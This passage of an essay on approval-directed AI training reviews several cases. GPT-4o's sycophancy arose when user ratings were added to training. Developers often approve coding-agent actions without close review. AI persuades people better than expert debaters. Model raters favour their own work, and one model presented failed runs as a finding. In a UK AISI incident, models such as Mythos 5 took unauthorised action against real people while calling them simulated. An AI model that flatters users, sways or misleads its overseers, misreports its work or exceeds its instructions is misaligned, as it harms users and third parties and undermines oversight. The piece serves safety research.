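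Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a foolish plan to leave his job. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the reward, the candid reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62, so training favours candour. At 45%, the totals are 0.62 and 0.68, and training favours flattery. If the weight started at 15%, two changes that each added 15 percentage points would therefore look harmless separately but cause sycophancy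 together.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on misuse by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it.

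The A/B test was very unlikely to expose the fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two answers, and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers aren't good for anyone.

The best warning came from experienced staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

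By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let poor behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

### Approval from the person being flattered

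Myopic training would not have prevented this, because flattery is a single-step hack that can earn a thumbs-up with one reply. The fault was in the ratings themselves. Users gave them roughly as an overseer would in approval-directed training, judging one reply in one situation, usually before they could know how the advice would turn out.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a poor form of approval, however, because the users who gave them were the people the replies were meant to please. This is like having the manager of the flooded bookshop, rather than the owner of the printing firm, score the assistant's emails about the debt. Rawls would have excluded such a judge for having something to gain. Users also choose when to rate, so their ratings are not the random sample that Christiano's protocol requires. The episode therefore gives developers a strong reason not to rely on approval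 from whoever receives the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about an overseer who has hours to think and no stake in being praised.

The doubts of OpenAI's staff are some evidence that experienced testers can notice faults in individual replies that broad measurements miss. But the staff did not identify the fault, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless.

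It is also unclear from the episode how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI holds the data and neither of its accounts compares the update with a version trained without those ratings. But the episode does show that a leading developer could add users' approval to its training, run its usual tests and still release a model that flattered people.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might reduce flattery that people come to regret. But if a reply is rewarded for how satisfied the user is a month later, the model has an incentive to influence what the user thinks during that month. Byrnes gave a similar warning about far more capable systems. It is safer to have someone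 other than the user judge the reply the same day, with time to consider its likely effect on the user.

### Developers who give agents permission

People also use approval in ordinary work, to control agents rather than train them. A coding agent, for example, often asks the developer for permission before it runs a command or reads a file. Developers' responses show how carefully people judge concrete actions when they are trying to get something else done.

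Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use such agents. They recruited people in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after discarding those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously quick or otherwise doubtful. Half of these developers used agents every day. The survey asked how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review.

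For at least one kind of action, 64% of the developers said they often did so. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who were careful about the agent's code were not reliably careful about its actions. Of the 105 who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that finished code stays on the screen, so a developer can return to it. To answer a permission request, the developer has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of another task.

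Approval-directed training requires its overseer to make the same kind of prediction. Ngo objected that it is difficult to judge an action before its results are known. The survey suggests that busy people may also not try very hard to do so.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, against 43% of those who hadn't). The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey questioned developers only once, so it cannot show that awareness makes them less careful.

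Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may have no record to consult when something goes wrong. Developers who want to train an agent on past approvals also need a record of each action, so that they can rescore a sample more carefully. A list of approvals alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show which were considered and which were automatic.

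The effect of inattention on training depends on what people overlook. Suppose the owner of the printing firm reads a random 30% of her assistant's drafts, scores those +1 or −1, and gives the rest +1 unread. Good drafts average +1, and bad ones average 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = +0.4. Good drafts still score higher, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.6, so the assistant learns more slowly. This fits Christiano's expectation that a careless overseer gets a listless agent. But if she reads the short drafts and approves every long one unread, a bad long draft scores +1 and a bad short one −1, so the assistant learns to put its bad ideas in long drafts. The developers' inattention was not random either, because their scrutiny varied with the kind of action.

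These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues did not check whether any approval was a mistake, and they note that a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look. Some developers may also have supervised the agent in other ways, since 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when necessary. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

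An overseer in training has some advantages over these developers. Under Christiano's protocol, she judges only a small sample of actions, and this can be her whole job. She could also ask for a clearer view of each action. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This may be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs, but showing what an action would change gives a rater something definite to check.

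### When the agent can argue its case

An overseer who reads everything may still be swayed by it. The wording of a problem can affect even professional philosophers' judgments, and today's models can influence an overseer in many more ways than by choosing flattering words.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

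The debaters raised agreement by an average of 8.3 points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by about 13. Of the people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any moment in their earlier conversations. This brought them to 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind the AI. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

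The effect extended beyond what people say about politics. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

None of the participants was rating an AI's actions, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. An overseer who knows her job is to find faults may be harder to persuade. She may also be right to change her mind, if the agent tells her something true that she didn't know. But the results make it risky to assume that a rater's intelligence will protect her from an agent that has learned to win her approval. The dangers Hackenburg and colleagues list include an AI using persuasion to influence its auditors.

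The experiment with shorter replies suggests a partial defence. The owner of the printing firm could limit her assistant to fifty words when it explains each draft. This would probably weaken its influence but not remove it, since the restricted AI still moved opinions about as far as a coached champion debater. The limit would also leave out useful information, because a long explanation may persuade her by giving her more facts, which she needs to judge the draft. She might do better to get those facts from the customer's file, or from a second person whose job is to argue against the draft.

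### Models that rate other models' work

A developer who wants more ratings than people can supply has to use a model as the overseer. This avoids rater boredom and hourly wages, but the model may have consistent biases, which do not average out across ratings.

One of these is a model's preference for its own work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each model by the share of requirements it met from the list Epoch would apply to an employee. The leading models scored 65% in October 2026, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard.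 The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

A mistake from the October tests shows why poor self-assessment matters. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. If the same model had been the overseer, it might well have approved the experiment.

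Measuring such a bias is hard because a model that chooses its own answer may be right to do so. Epoch used its own standard for good work, though a different employer might want different things. Another approach is to compare answers of about equal quality. If a model picks its own answer in 65 of 100 such pairs, when an unbiased judge would pick it in about 50, the 15 extra choices suggest favouritism.

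Other researchers tested how well models check actions for danger in coding and software tool use. The models missed more risky actions when they had just produced the action themselves, earlier in the same conversation, than when the same action appeared in a fresh conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect. Developers often test such checkers on a fixed set of examples from other sources, which can make them look more reliable than they will be in use.

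The effect of self-preference on training depends on what the rater has to decide. If a model rates only emails it wrote itself and adds 0.1 to every score, their ranking doesn't change. The bias does harm when the rater decides whether an email is good enough to send, or chooses between the assistant's draft and the owner's. A firm that let its model make those decisions could replace good human work with worse work and see its average ratings rise. The owner could discover this by scoring a random sample herself without knowing who wrote each piece.

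### Right verdicts and wrong actions

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test whether a model that can correctly say an action is wrong will also avoid taking it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was evaluating models' cybersecurity skills when some of them took unauthorised action against real people unconnected to the evaluation. The most serious case involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

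Mythos 5 had described the people affected as a simulated part of the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether it would have stopped if it had known the people were real.

The researchers returned to the point just before the harmful action. On a long task, an agent often works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the person concerned was real and had no part in the evaluation. They then let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and exceed its instructions.

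With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the action would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with sixteen additions, it took the action in every attempt the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to, it took the action in 3 of 25 attempts.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently acted in circumstances where they had said that acting would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never took the action, but this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

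The models' reasoning gave limited warning. When they took the action, they considered possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of attempts, depending on the model. When they did, they often then said that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons for this belief more often than the others. For instance, it inferred that a person was an AI from a file showing only that he used AI tools. An overseer who rated the action together with this explanation might have accepted both.

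Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained it. The experiments also ran with certain safeguards switched off, and behaviour in a simulation may differ from behaviour in ordinary use. The experiments are still strong evidence that a model can correctly judge an action to be wrong and take it anyway. Christiano had warned in 2014 that an agent might not do what it had learned people would approve of.

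A developer might try to exploit the gap by asking a separate copy of the model to judge each action beforehand and blocking those it judges wrong. In these experiments, that would have stopped many of the harmful attempts, provided the copy had the added evidence and was asked the right question. With only the original summary, the check would probably have let most of them through, because Mythos 5 tended to give the wrong verdict in that case as well.

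The results suggest that in approval-directed training, the overseer should rate what a model does in its ordinary work as well as its answers to questions about right and wrong. If she mostly rates the answers, she may get a model that answers well but acts differently. Her assistant may correctly tell her that it would be wrong to threaten a flooded customer with a lawsuit, yet make that threat after it has spent a long day chasing debts, so she also needs to read some of the emails it writes to such customers at that point.
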